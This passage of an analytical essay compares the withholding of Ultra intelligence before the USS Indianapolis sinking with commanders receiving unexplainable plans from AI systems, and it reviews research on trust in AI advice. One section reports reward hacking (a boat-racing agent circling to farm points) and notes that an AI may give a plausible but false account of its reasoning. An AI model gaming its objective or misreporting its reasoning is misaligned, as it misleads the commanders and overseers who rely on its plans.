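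McVay zigzagged by day, changing course repeatedly so that a submarine captain could not easily predict where the ship would be when his torpedoes arrived. Between 7.30 and 8 p.m. on 29 July, when visibility was poor, McVay told the officer of the watch to stop zigzagging. He later said that from what he knew there was little chance of an attack, "in fact no possibility".

The sky cleared at times later that evening. I-58 surfaced shortly after 11.30, and her captain, Mochitsura Hashimoto, saw the cruiser almost at once. Just after midnight he fired six torpedoes. Two hit, and *Indianapolis* sank in about 12 minutes.

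Pacific Fleet codebreakers soon read Hashimoto's report of a sinking. They could not decipher the type of ship or its position, and by then their colleagues put little trust in Japanese claims, so no one compared the report with the movements of American ships. The officers at Leyte did not report the cruiser missing when she failed to arrive. A patrol pilot saw men in the water on 2 August. Of the 1,196 men aboard, about 880 died. The navy admitted in 1946 that if its officers had believed the decrypt, rescuers might have found the survivors within 24 hours of the sinking.

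### The court martial

A court of inquiry recommended trying McVay. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, disagreed. He considered the failure to zigzag an error of judgment but not gross negligence, and proposed a letter of reprimand. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, wanted a court-martial, and the secretary of the navy ordered one before the Inspector General had finished investigating.

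The trial lasted from 3 to 19 December 1945. The court acquitted McVay of failing to order his crew to abandon ship in time. It convicted him of negligently putting the ship at risk by not zigzagging in good visibility, in an area where "enemy submarines might be encountered". It sentenced him to lose 100 places on the promotion list, but all seven judges recommended clemency, and the secretary cancelled the penalty.

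The navy defended the verdict at a Senate hearing in 1999. In *Statement of RADM John D. Hutson, JAGC, USN*, its chief lawyer, Hutson (1999), argued that the judges had to assess McVay on the information he had, including the periscope report, which McVay had mentioned in his orders for the night. Hutson considered Ultra irrelevant because McVay had no access to it. He added that it would not have helped, since it showed only that two submarines had left for an area "roughly the size of Australia".

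The information in the dispatches was better than this. They named four submarines and gave a patrol area for each. Pacific Fleet headquarters later calculated that the attacking submarine had been about 260 miles from its assigned position. A circle with that radius covers less than a tenth of the area of Australia. McVay could therefore have learned from the decrypts that a submarine was probably patrolling within a day or so of his route, though not where I-58 was.

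It is also uncertain whether zigzagging would have saved the ship. Hutson quotes Hashimoto's testimony that zigzagging would have required "some changes in the maneuvering" but no change in how he fired. Captain William Toti, who commanded a later submarine named *Indianapolis*, understood Hashimoto to mean that he would have sunk the cruiser anyway. Toti pointed out in *The Sinking of the Indy & Responsibility of Command* (1999) that I-58 could have tried again or used the manned suicide torpedoes she carried.

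Hashimoto fired from about 1,600 yards. A torpedo running at 45 knots covers that distance in roughly a minute, and a ship at 17 knots moves nearly 600 yards in the same time. A turn in that minute might have made the torpedoes miss, but the timing would have been lucky. Earlier turns could have complicated Hashimoto's approach. Hutson replied that the charge required only that zigzagging would have reduced the risk, not that it would have saved the ship.

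### What Congress changed

The survivors campaigned for decades to clear their captain, McVay, who killed himself in 1968. Senior officers still opposed exoneration at the 1999 hearing, and the navy's leaders had called it "rewriting history", according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *USS Indianapolis* (1999). The following year Congress passed a resolution recognising McVay's "lack of culpability" for the loss of the ship and her men. A member of the House noted in the Congressional Record (2001) that the court martial had never seen the classified intelligence.

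In July 2001 the secretary of the navy had the resolution placed in McVay's file (England, 2001, *Addition to Personnel Record of Rear Admiral Charles McVay, III*). The conviction also remained there, and a navy spokesman told the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2001) that the secretary had no legal authority to overturn it. The resolution and the conviction do not strictly contradict each other, because the court never charged McVay with causing the loss of the ship. Toti thought this distinction meaningless, since no one would have known that McVay had stopped zigzagging if the ship had arrived.

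### Blaming the man without the facts

Hutson's rule is fair in that an officer should not answer for ignoring a secret that no one told him. But in McVay's case it also excluded evidence that could have explained his decision. He had asked a senior officer about the enemy and heard of no threat. The routing staff had given him old and doubtful sightings, and an operations office had told them that he did not need an escort. He could reasonably take this to mean that the people with better information were not worried. The commanders of PQ 17's escort had inferred the opposite from their orders, that the enemy must be close.

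Admiral Donald Pilling, the navy's second most senior officer, defended the conviction on a different principle. In *Statement of Admiral Donald L. Pilling* (Pilling, 1999), he argued that a captain has nearly absolute authority over his ship and must therefore accept "absolute accountability" for her. McVay himself had said that he could not shirk the responsibility of command, but his authority covered only his course and speed, not what Carter and Naquin told him. The Pearl Harbor committee had concluded in 1946 that a well-run organisation closely matches responsibility with authority, and that officials should give subordinates "the benefit of significant information".

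The navy did not apply Pilling's principle to the men who withheld the warning. It sent disciplinary letters to four other officers for their part in overlooking the ship's failure to arrive, but later withdrew the letters. Neither Carter nor Naquin received one. When an organisation punishes only the last person to make a decision, others have little reason to check what that person knows.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Intelligence Pertaining to the Loss of USS Indianapolis*, the navy kept the decrypts from McVay because commanders could use Ultra only for a major strategic advantage, which one cruiser's voyage did not offer. That rule fits poorly with the daily use of Ultra to send submarines after individual convoys, although together those attacks were cutting off Japan's supplies. Pacific Fleet headquarters gave a more practical reason in August 1945. U-boats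 in the Atlantic had used their radios so often that direction-finding could account for a warning about them, but Japanese submarines transmitted so rarely that the Americans obtained only about one direction-finding bearing every three months. Headquarters also feared that diverting ships after every doubtful report would cause confusion and collisions.

These arguments justify withholding the decrypts from McVay, but not leaving the decision to him. Naquin's office could have ordered him to zigzag day and night, or found him an escort, without giving a reason. After the sinking, the Pacific Fleet began escorting every ship with more than 500 people aboard between Ulithi, an American base in the western Pacific, and the Philippines. Captains could benefit from this without knowing anything about codebreaking.

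## Ultra compared with machine plans that cannot be explained

Before the *Indianapolis* sailed, Carter and Naquin both knew that four Japanese submarines were at sea, and either could have told McVay why his route was dangerous. Some military writers now expect commanders to receive plans from artificial intelligence (AI) systems that no one can explain. People often call such a system a black box because its users can see its inputs and outputs but not how one leads to the other.

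Hill and Blair (2025) make this argument most directly in *Alien Oracles*. Andrew Hill teaches at the US Army War College, and Dustin Blair is an officer at the army's Cyber Command. They ask how a commander could justifiably trust a plan that looks wrong to him and that he cannot understand.

### Why Hill and Blair expect plans no one understands

Hill and Blair begin by claiming that AI systems will become better strategists than people in some complex fields. The systems can find faint patterns in enormous amounts of data and practise against themselves without copying human examples. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess, shogi and Go within hours of starting to play.

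Hill and Blair then argue that the more original a machine's plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to see why the plan is good. Their example is the 37th move in a game of Go between AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Go masters thought AlphaGo's move was a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal.

Hill and Blair also doubt that explanations will solve the problem. The calculation behind a plan may not translate into human terms, and a system asked for its reasons may produce a plausible story that has little to do with how it reached its answer. They compare this to telling a child that Santa Claus brought the presents.

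*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that learn by trial and error over millions of simulated games. This training can lead them to strategies no human would consider, but it can also make them unexplainable and unpredictable. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Gamebreaker, in which AI systems looked for ways to exploit the rules of commercial war games. But the paper also warns against treating military AI as one technology. A program that searches for loopholes in a war game is much more likely to produce a baffling plan than one that drafts orders from existing doctrine.

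Hill and Blair's main historical example is the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. General Ulysses S. Grant decided to abandon his supply lines and attack the city from the rear. General William Tecumseh Sherman expected a disaster but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell.

Sherman, though, understood how Grant's plan was meant to work, and objected because he thought it too risky. He also knew Grant personally. And Hill and Blair chose as their example a bold plan that succeeded. We can't tell from Vicksburg alone how often such trust is justified, because we would also have to count the bold plans that failed.

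### The proposed checks

Hill and Blair propose checking the plans by giving the same problem to several AI systems that different teams have developed independently. If the systems reach similar answers, the plan goes to the commander. Hill and Blair take the idea from the artillery, which fires only when two independent calculations of the aim agree within a set tolerance.

If the systems disagree, people investigate why. This too resembles gunnery, where observers note how far the first shells miss and use that to correct the aim. The comparisons would run at machine speed, so the commander would see only the plans that had passed and the disagreements that needed his attention.

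### The nearest published comparison with Ultra

Hill and Blair do not mention Ultra. Laird's *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age* (2026) comes closer, but it focuses on the contest between the codebreakers' machines and the German cipher machines. Laird sees this contest as an early version of the competition between states over AI, and argues that the Allies' advantage came from the organisation around the machines. He briefly mentions decisions about which convoys to sacrifice to protect Ultra, without naming any. He does not discuss the officers who had to act on guidance they could not examine, so a comparison on that point has to start from the wartime cases.

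A convoy commodore who received a new course in 1941 could not see the reason for it, and a commander given a machine's unexplained plan would be in the same position. Both would judge the guidance mainly by what happened when they followed it, and both might fail to notice when it got worse. After Bletchley became unable to read the U-boat cipher in February 1942, the Admiralty's signals to convoys looked the same as before. A machine's plans might likewise look as certain as ever after the enemy had changed his methods in a way that its training did not cover.

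### Withheld reasons and missing reasons

For every order based on Ultra, someone knew the intelligence behind it. An officer had read the German text, and he could show it to a colleague or ask Bletchley whether a place name was certain. When Pound ordered convoy PQ 17 to scatter, he could have told its escort that no one knew whether *Tirpitz* had sailed. The reasons were secret, but a superior could release them, and historians could eventually compare the orders with the decrypts.

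A commander who receives a plan from an opaque machine may have no one who can explain it to him. The machine's developers could describe how they trained and tested it, but not why it produced one plan rather than another. The commander could question the machine, but he would have to check its answer too.

The British also gave false explanations when they attributed decrypts to an invented spy, Boniface. But the people who wrote those reports knew the attribution was false and could tell a trusted officer the truth. If a machine produces a reassuring but false account of its own reasoning, everyone may believe it. A fluent account could also win trust for a bad plan, whereas Boniface probably made good intelligence look worse than it was.

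Even if nobody could explain a machine's plan, a commander's staff could still inspect many parts of it. They could check whether a bridge in the plan would carry tanks, or whether there was enough fuel, without knowing why the machine had chosen that bridge.

### Checking a fact and checking a plan

Ultra mostly supplied facts, such as a convoy's route, and an aircraft sent to disguise the source could often confirm them before anyone attacked.

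Codebreakers could sometimes test an inference too. In 1942 American codebreakers thought that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway Island. Arena Magazine's *Always Listening* recounts how the Americans sent an uncoded message saying that Midway's freshwater plant had broken down. Soon afterwards they read a Japanese report that AF was short of water. The test took almost no effort, and it confirmed the inference before the navy committed its ships.

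A staff could test some premises of a machine's plan in the same way, but no scout could confirm beforehand that the plan would win. A plan may also depend on many premises. If it depends on six independent premises, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74 per cent.

A plan also includes decisions about which losses are worth accepting. When a decrypt gave a tanker's position, a British commander still had to decide how many aircrews to risk in sinking it. A machine's recommendation to attack already includes that decision, perhaps based on a measure of success the commander has never seen. The closest wartime equivalent is the unexplained order to a corps commander, who also received a finished plan, but the general who wrote that order wanted the same victory and would have to answer for a defeat.

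Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the Army War College, makes a related distinction in *From Reliability to Fit*. Pfaff thinks reliability is a good basis for trusting a machine that describes the present. If the machine identifies a vehicle as an enemy tank, someone can in principle go and look, and engineers can retrain the machine if it is wrong. Measures of reliability help least when the machine predicts what an enemy will do or recommends a plan, because no one can know in advance whether it is right, and people may still disagree afterwards.

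He borrows from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King the distinction between a puzzle, which has a right answer that more data can help to find, and a mystery, which has no objectively correct answer however much data one collects. The position of a German division was a puzzle, but what Rommel and von Arnim would do in February 1943, when they had not yet agreed on it themselves, was much closer to a mystery. Allied staffs had already found that an authentic decrypt could lead to a bad forecast.

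Pfaff wants commanders to judge how well the whole team of people and machines fits its surroundings, by asking whether it notices what matters, produces plausible explanations, and corrects itself as events unfold. He compares the team to a predator, which can miss some of its prey as long as it catches enough to survive. This test would suit a staff that makes many small decisions and quickly sees the results. It helps less with an order like Pound's, which he could give only once and could not take back.

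### A source that pursues a goal

Ultra could mislead its readers, but the system that produced it had no goals apart from those of the people running it. An AI system may behave as if it has goals of its own, because its developers train it to achieve a measurable result that may not be exactly what they want.

In 2016, researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They rewarded it for its score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course, and assumed this would teach it to race. Instead the program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, but on average the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

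Anyone watching the game could see that the boat was not racing, but a commander reading a plan could not so easily tell what the system behind it had learned to achieve. If its developers had rewarded the system for winning simulated battles, it might have learned to exploit the simulator's scoring, as systems in the Gamebreaker programme were meant to do. A plan that did this could look just as original as a brilliant one.

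### How much a good record proves

Hill and Blair want trust to be based on results. Some people who could not examine Ultra probably did judge it by its results, as the French seem to have judged the American estimates. How much a good record proves depends largely on how long it is.

If a source fails in a proportion *p* of cases, and each case is independent, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a record, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would give the record only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

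| Trials without a failure | 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 30 | 10 per cent |
| 100 | 3 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |

An officer who had checked 300 facts from Ultra and found them all correct could be fairly confident that no more than about one in a hundred was wrong. A staff that had followed a machine through five successful campaigns could be just as confident only that its failure rate was below about 45 per cent. The true rate might be far lower, but a machine that failed 45 per cent of the time would still succeed in five campaigns in a row about once in 20 attempts. If one of the five campaigns had failed, the upper bound would rise to about 66 per cent.

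Even these figures are too favourable to the machine, because they depend on the campaigns being independent and comparable. An officer checking ships' positions does much the same thing each time, but campaigns differ in terrain, weather and purpose. An enemy who has lost twice to a machine's plans will also try to work out how it makes them. Five victories over the same exhausted army may be little evidence of how the machine would do against a fresh one.

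The calculation also assumes that everyone can recognise a failure. Pfaff points out that the best available plan may fail and that a plan based on a false correlation may succeed. People may also misreport the results. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recalls that the Americans in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the numbers to please their superiors, and according to a study he cites, only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the count was an effective measure.

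Selection can also create an impressive record. Suppose that 32 companies each offer a machine whose plans work half the time. Each machine has a 1 in 32 chance of succeeding five times in a row by luck, so on average one of them will. An army that looked only at records would probably buy that one.

Simulations can supply far more trials. After 3,000 simulated campaigns without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.1 per cent. That bound would apply only to campaigns like those in the simulator, and it would not measure how often the simulator was wrong about the enemy.

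### When several machines agree

Several independent systems could partly make up for a short record. If three systems each advise for or against an attack, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time with independent errors, all three are wrong together in 0.1 per cent of cases and right together in about 73 per cent. When all three agree, their advice is therefore wrong only about once in 730 times.

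Now suppose that half of each system's errors have a shared cause, such as misleading data about the enemy. All three systems are then wrong together in about 5 per cent of cases, and when they agree, their advice is wrong about one time in 17. Using three systems is still better than relying on one, but the benefit is much smaller. Using different developers would help only if they did not use the same data, the same simulator or similar methods.

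The artillery had an easier problem because the physics is known. Two crews aiming at the same target should calculate nearly the same answer, and if both are wrong, an observer can see where the shell falls. A campaign may have several good plans, so two excellent systems could disagree without either being wrong. They might agree more readily on a conventional plan than on the kind of original plan that Hill and Blair most want to use. A disagreement would then go to a human who, on Hill and Blair's own premise, might not understand either plan.

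One system could get round this problem by proposing a plan and having the others look for ways to defeat it. They would not all have to think of the same plan, and people might find a specific weakness easier to understand than the reasons for the whole plan. But if the systems shared a blind spot, they would all miss the same weakness.

People may also misuse the results of such comparisons. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI system. The system combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the examples so that the combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the assessments agreed.

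When participants could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, although agreement did not make it more likely to be right. Seeing a disagreement did not change what they did. The researchers had deliberately made agreement uninformative, so the experiment does not show that agreement is useless. Hill and Blair would have machines compare the assessments, so a commander would not have to notice a disagreement himself. But they rely on people to investigate any disagreement the machines flag, and the participants who saw this kind of warning made no use of it.

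### Experiments on following AI advice

Other recent experiments have tested whether people accept advice from machines too easily. The results vary with the task and the people, and none came close to reproducing the pressure of a wartime headquarters.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 young civilians from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI system or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers told some participants that the adviser had been tested extensively and others that it was still being tested.

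In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, whether the advice was good or bad, and the civilians in 9 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made little difference to them. So the cadets gave weight to a claim about the adviser's record without any account of its reasoning.

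Both groups apparently rejected correct advice far more often, in 44 to 45 per cent of trials. That figure may be too high. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their total of 516 trials for the cadets is close to what one would expect if they had counted every easy round with AI advice. If so, some cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had already answered correctly. The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, so military training may not explain the whole difference between the groups.

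The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, much as a submarine captain could look for the convoy he had been told to expect. Participants had much less to check in the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They picked questions that the AI system they used nearly always got wrong.

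In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36 per cent of the time without AI, but only 6 per cent when they could consult it. In another, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on the researchers' scale, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. People were somewhat more careful when they won ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. But in the experiment where the researchers repeated these stakes before every question, people with AI declined only 8 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent without it.

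Few commanders would use a machine that was nearly always wrong, and newer models answered most of the film questions correctly. The finding about declining to answer is more worrying. A commander can often wait, send another patrol, or admit that he does not know where the enemy is. If a confident recommendation makes him less likely to do any of these, it could do harm even when he has the authority to refuse it.

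An explanation may not make much difference. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide an imaginary pension among 11 investments, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each then saw one of two AI recommendations, one riskier than the other, and could revise their choice. Half also received a short paragraph explaining the recommendation.

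People's final choices reflected about 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations. Of the participants, 81 per cent changed their portfolios, and those who did generally moved about halfway towards the advice. Including the paragraph of reasons made no detectable difference. The researchers ran the experiment in spring 2024 with models that are now old, and a longer explanation might have had more effect.

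A commander could not always compromise as these investors did. A person can move half of a pension, but an army that carries out half of a plan like Grant's could end up with neither supplies nor the city.

### The case for accepting tested advice

Rejecting a machine's advice can also kill people, so a rule that people should ignore machines they do not fully understand would not always prevent deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under stress, rejected this identification in favor of their own mistaken judgment.

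Hill and Blair add that an enemy may act on such advice while an army that demands explanations is still discussing it. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study that simulated a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders took longer to decide because they questioned an AI system's logic. Speed does not always matter this much. Montgomery had almost two weeks to prepare for Alam Halfa, so a few hours of questions would have done no harm. Their argument is much stronger for missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to act.

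Explanations may also give less protection than they seem to. If a machine can invent a convincing reason for a bad plan, a commander who insists on hearing one may only become more confident in the plan. Test results at least show what happened when people followed the machine's advice. Armies already trust experienced officers who cannot fully explain their judgment, as Sherman trusted Grant.

A commander could reasonably follow opaque advice that had done better than his own staff in many similar cases, if the tests were run honestly and the stakes were comparable. An army could collect hundreds of results in a few months for a routine task such as routing supplies, but it might never collect enough for a whole campaign.

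### Legal objections

In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, sets out the legal difficulties. The laws of war prohibit indiscriminate attacks, including those expected to harm civilians out of proportion to the military advantage. Boothby asks whether an attack can meet this standard if no one can predict what the AI process behind it will produce or reliably judge whether it will comply.

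Boothby also questions whether good test results are enough. A machine may have reached the right answers through faulty reasoning that could later produce a disastrous answer. Linking several systems may make this worse by creating a combined process that no one can explain, which would be a problem for Hill and Blair's proposal. People make mistakes too, but Boothby thinks others can usually identify a human error and learn from it, while they may never discover what went wrong inside a machine.

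He does not conclude that opaque systems are always unlawful. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set higher thresholds for more dangerous uses. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might need complete confidence. Testers would have to reproduce the data and tasks the system would meet in war and check whether it reliably warned its operator when something was wrong.

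In Boothby's view, a commander may assume that a system his government has reviewed and issued is lawful to use within its stated limits. Ultra's rules gave recipients a similar assurance by instructing them to treat the source as reliable. But a lawful system can still recommend a bad plan, just as Anderson kept his reserve in the wrong place even though Ultra was reliable.

### Command objections

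Commanders also have to justify their decisions to the people who carry them out. An article in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, argues that this becomes difficult when a commander cannot explain a machine's conclusion. An officer who ordered a dangerous attack on a machine's advice could tell his troops that its earlier plans had worked, but not why they had to take a particular hill. An army can function this way, since many officers in the war obeyed orders based on Ultra without being given reasons. But those officers were trusting a superior who knew more than they did, and a general who cannot explain a machine's plan may know no more about it than his soldiers do.

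Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, argue in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that armies should not accept such ignorance. They want military systems to be transparent and explainable to their users, and they blame part of the opacity on companies that keep their methods secret to protect their business. In those cases, as with Ultra, someone has the explanation but withholds it. Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest that companies could open their systems to trusted government partners under contract. This would help with trade secrets, but it would not explain a system that its own developers did not understand.

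They also think defence companies exaggerate what their products can do. Models often rely on the assumption that small changes in the situation will produce small changes in the result, which may not hold in battle. Their examples come from real planning and drone research, while Hill and Blair mostly describe future systems and extrapolate from board and video games. Commanders may face ordinary errors presented with great confidence long before they face plans too brilliant for them to understand.

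A writer for the Modern War Institute at West Point fears almost the opposite of what Hill and Blair expect. He thinks commanders who rely on AI may become unwilling to take bold risks, especially when the machine advises against them. On this view, a machine might have recommended, as Sherman did, that Grant keep his supply lines. Grant could have overruled it, but he would have had to explain afterwards why he ignored a system with a good record in favour of a plan that his most trusted general expected to fail.
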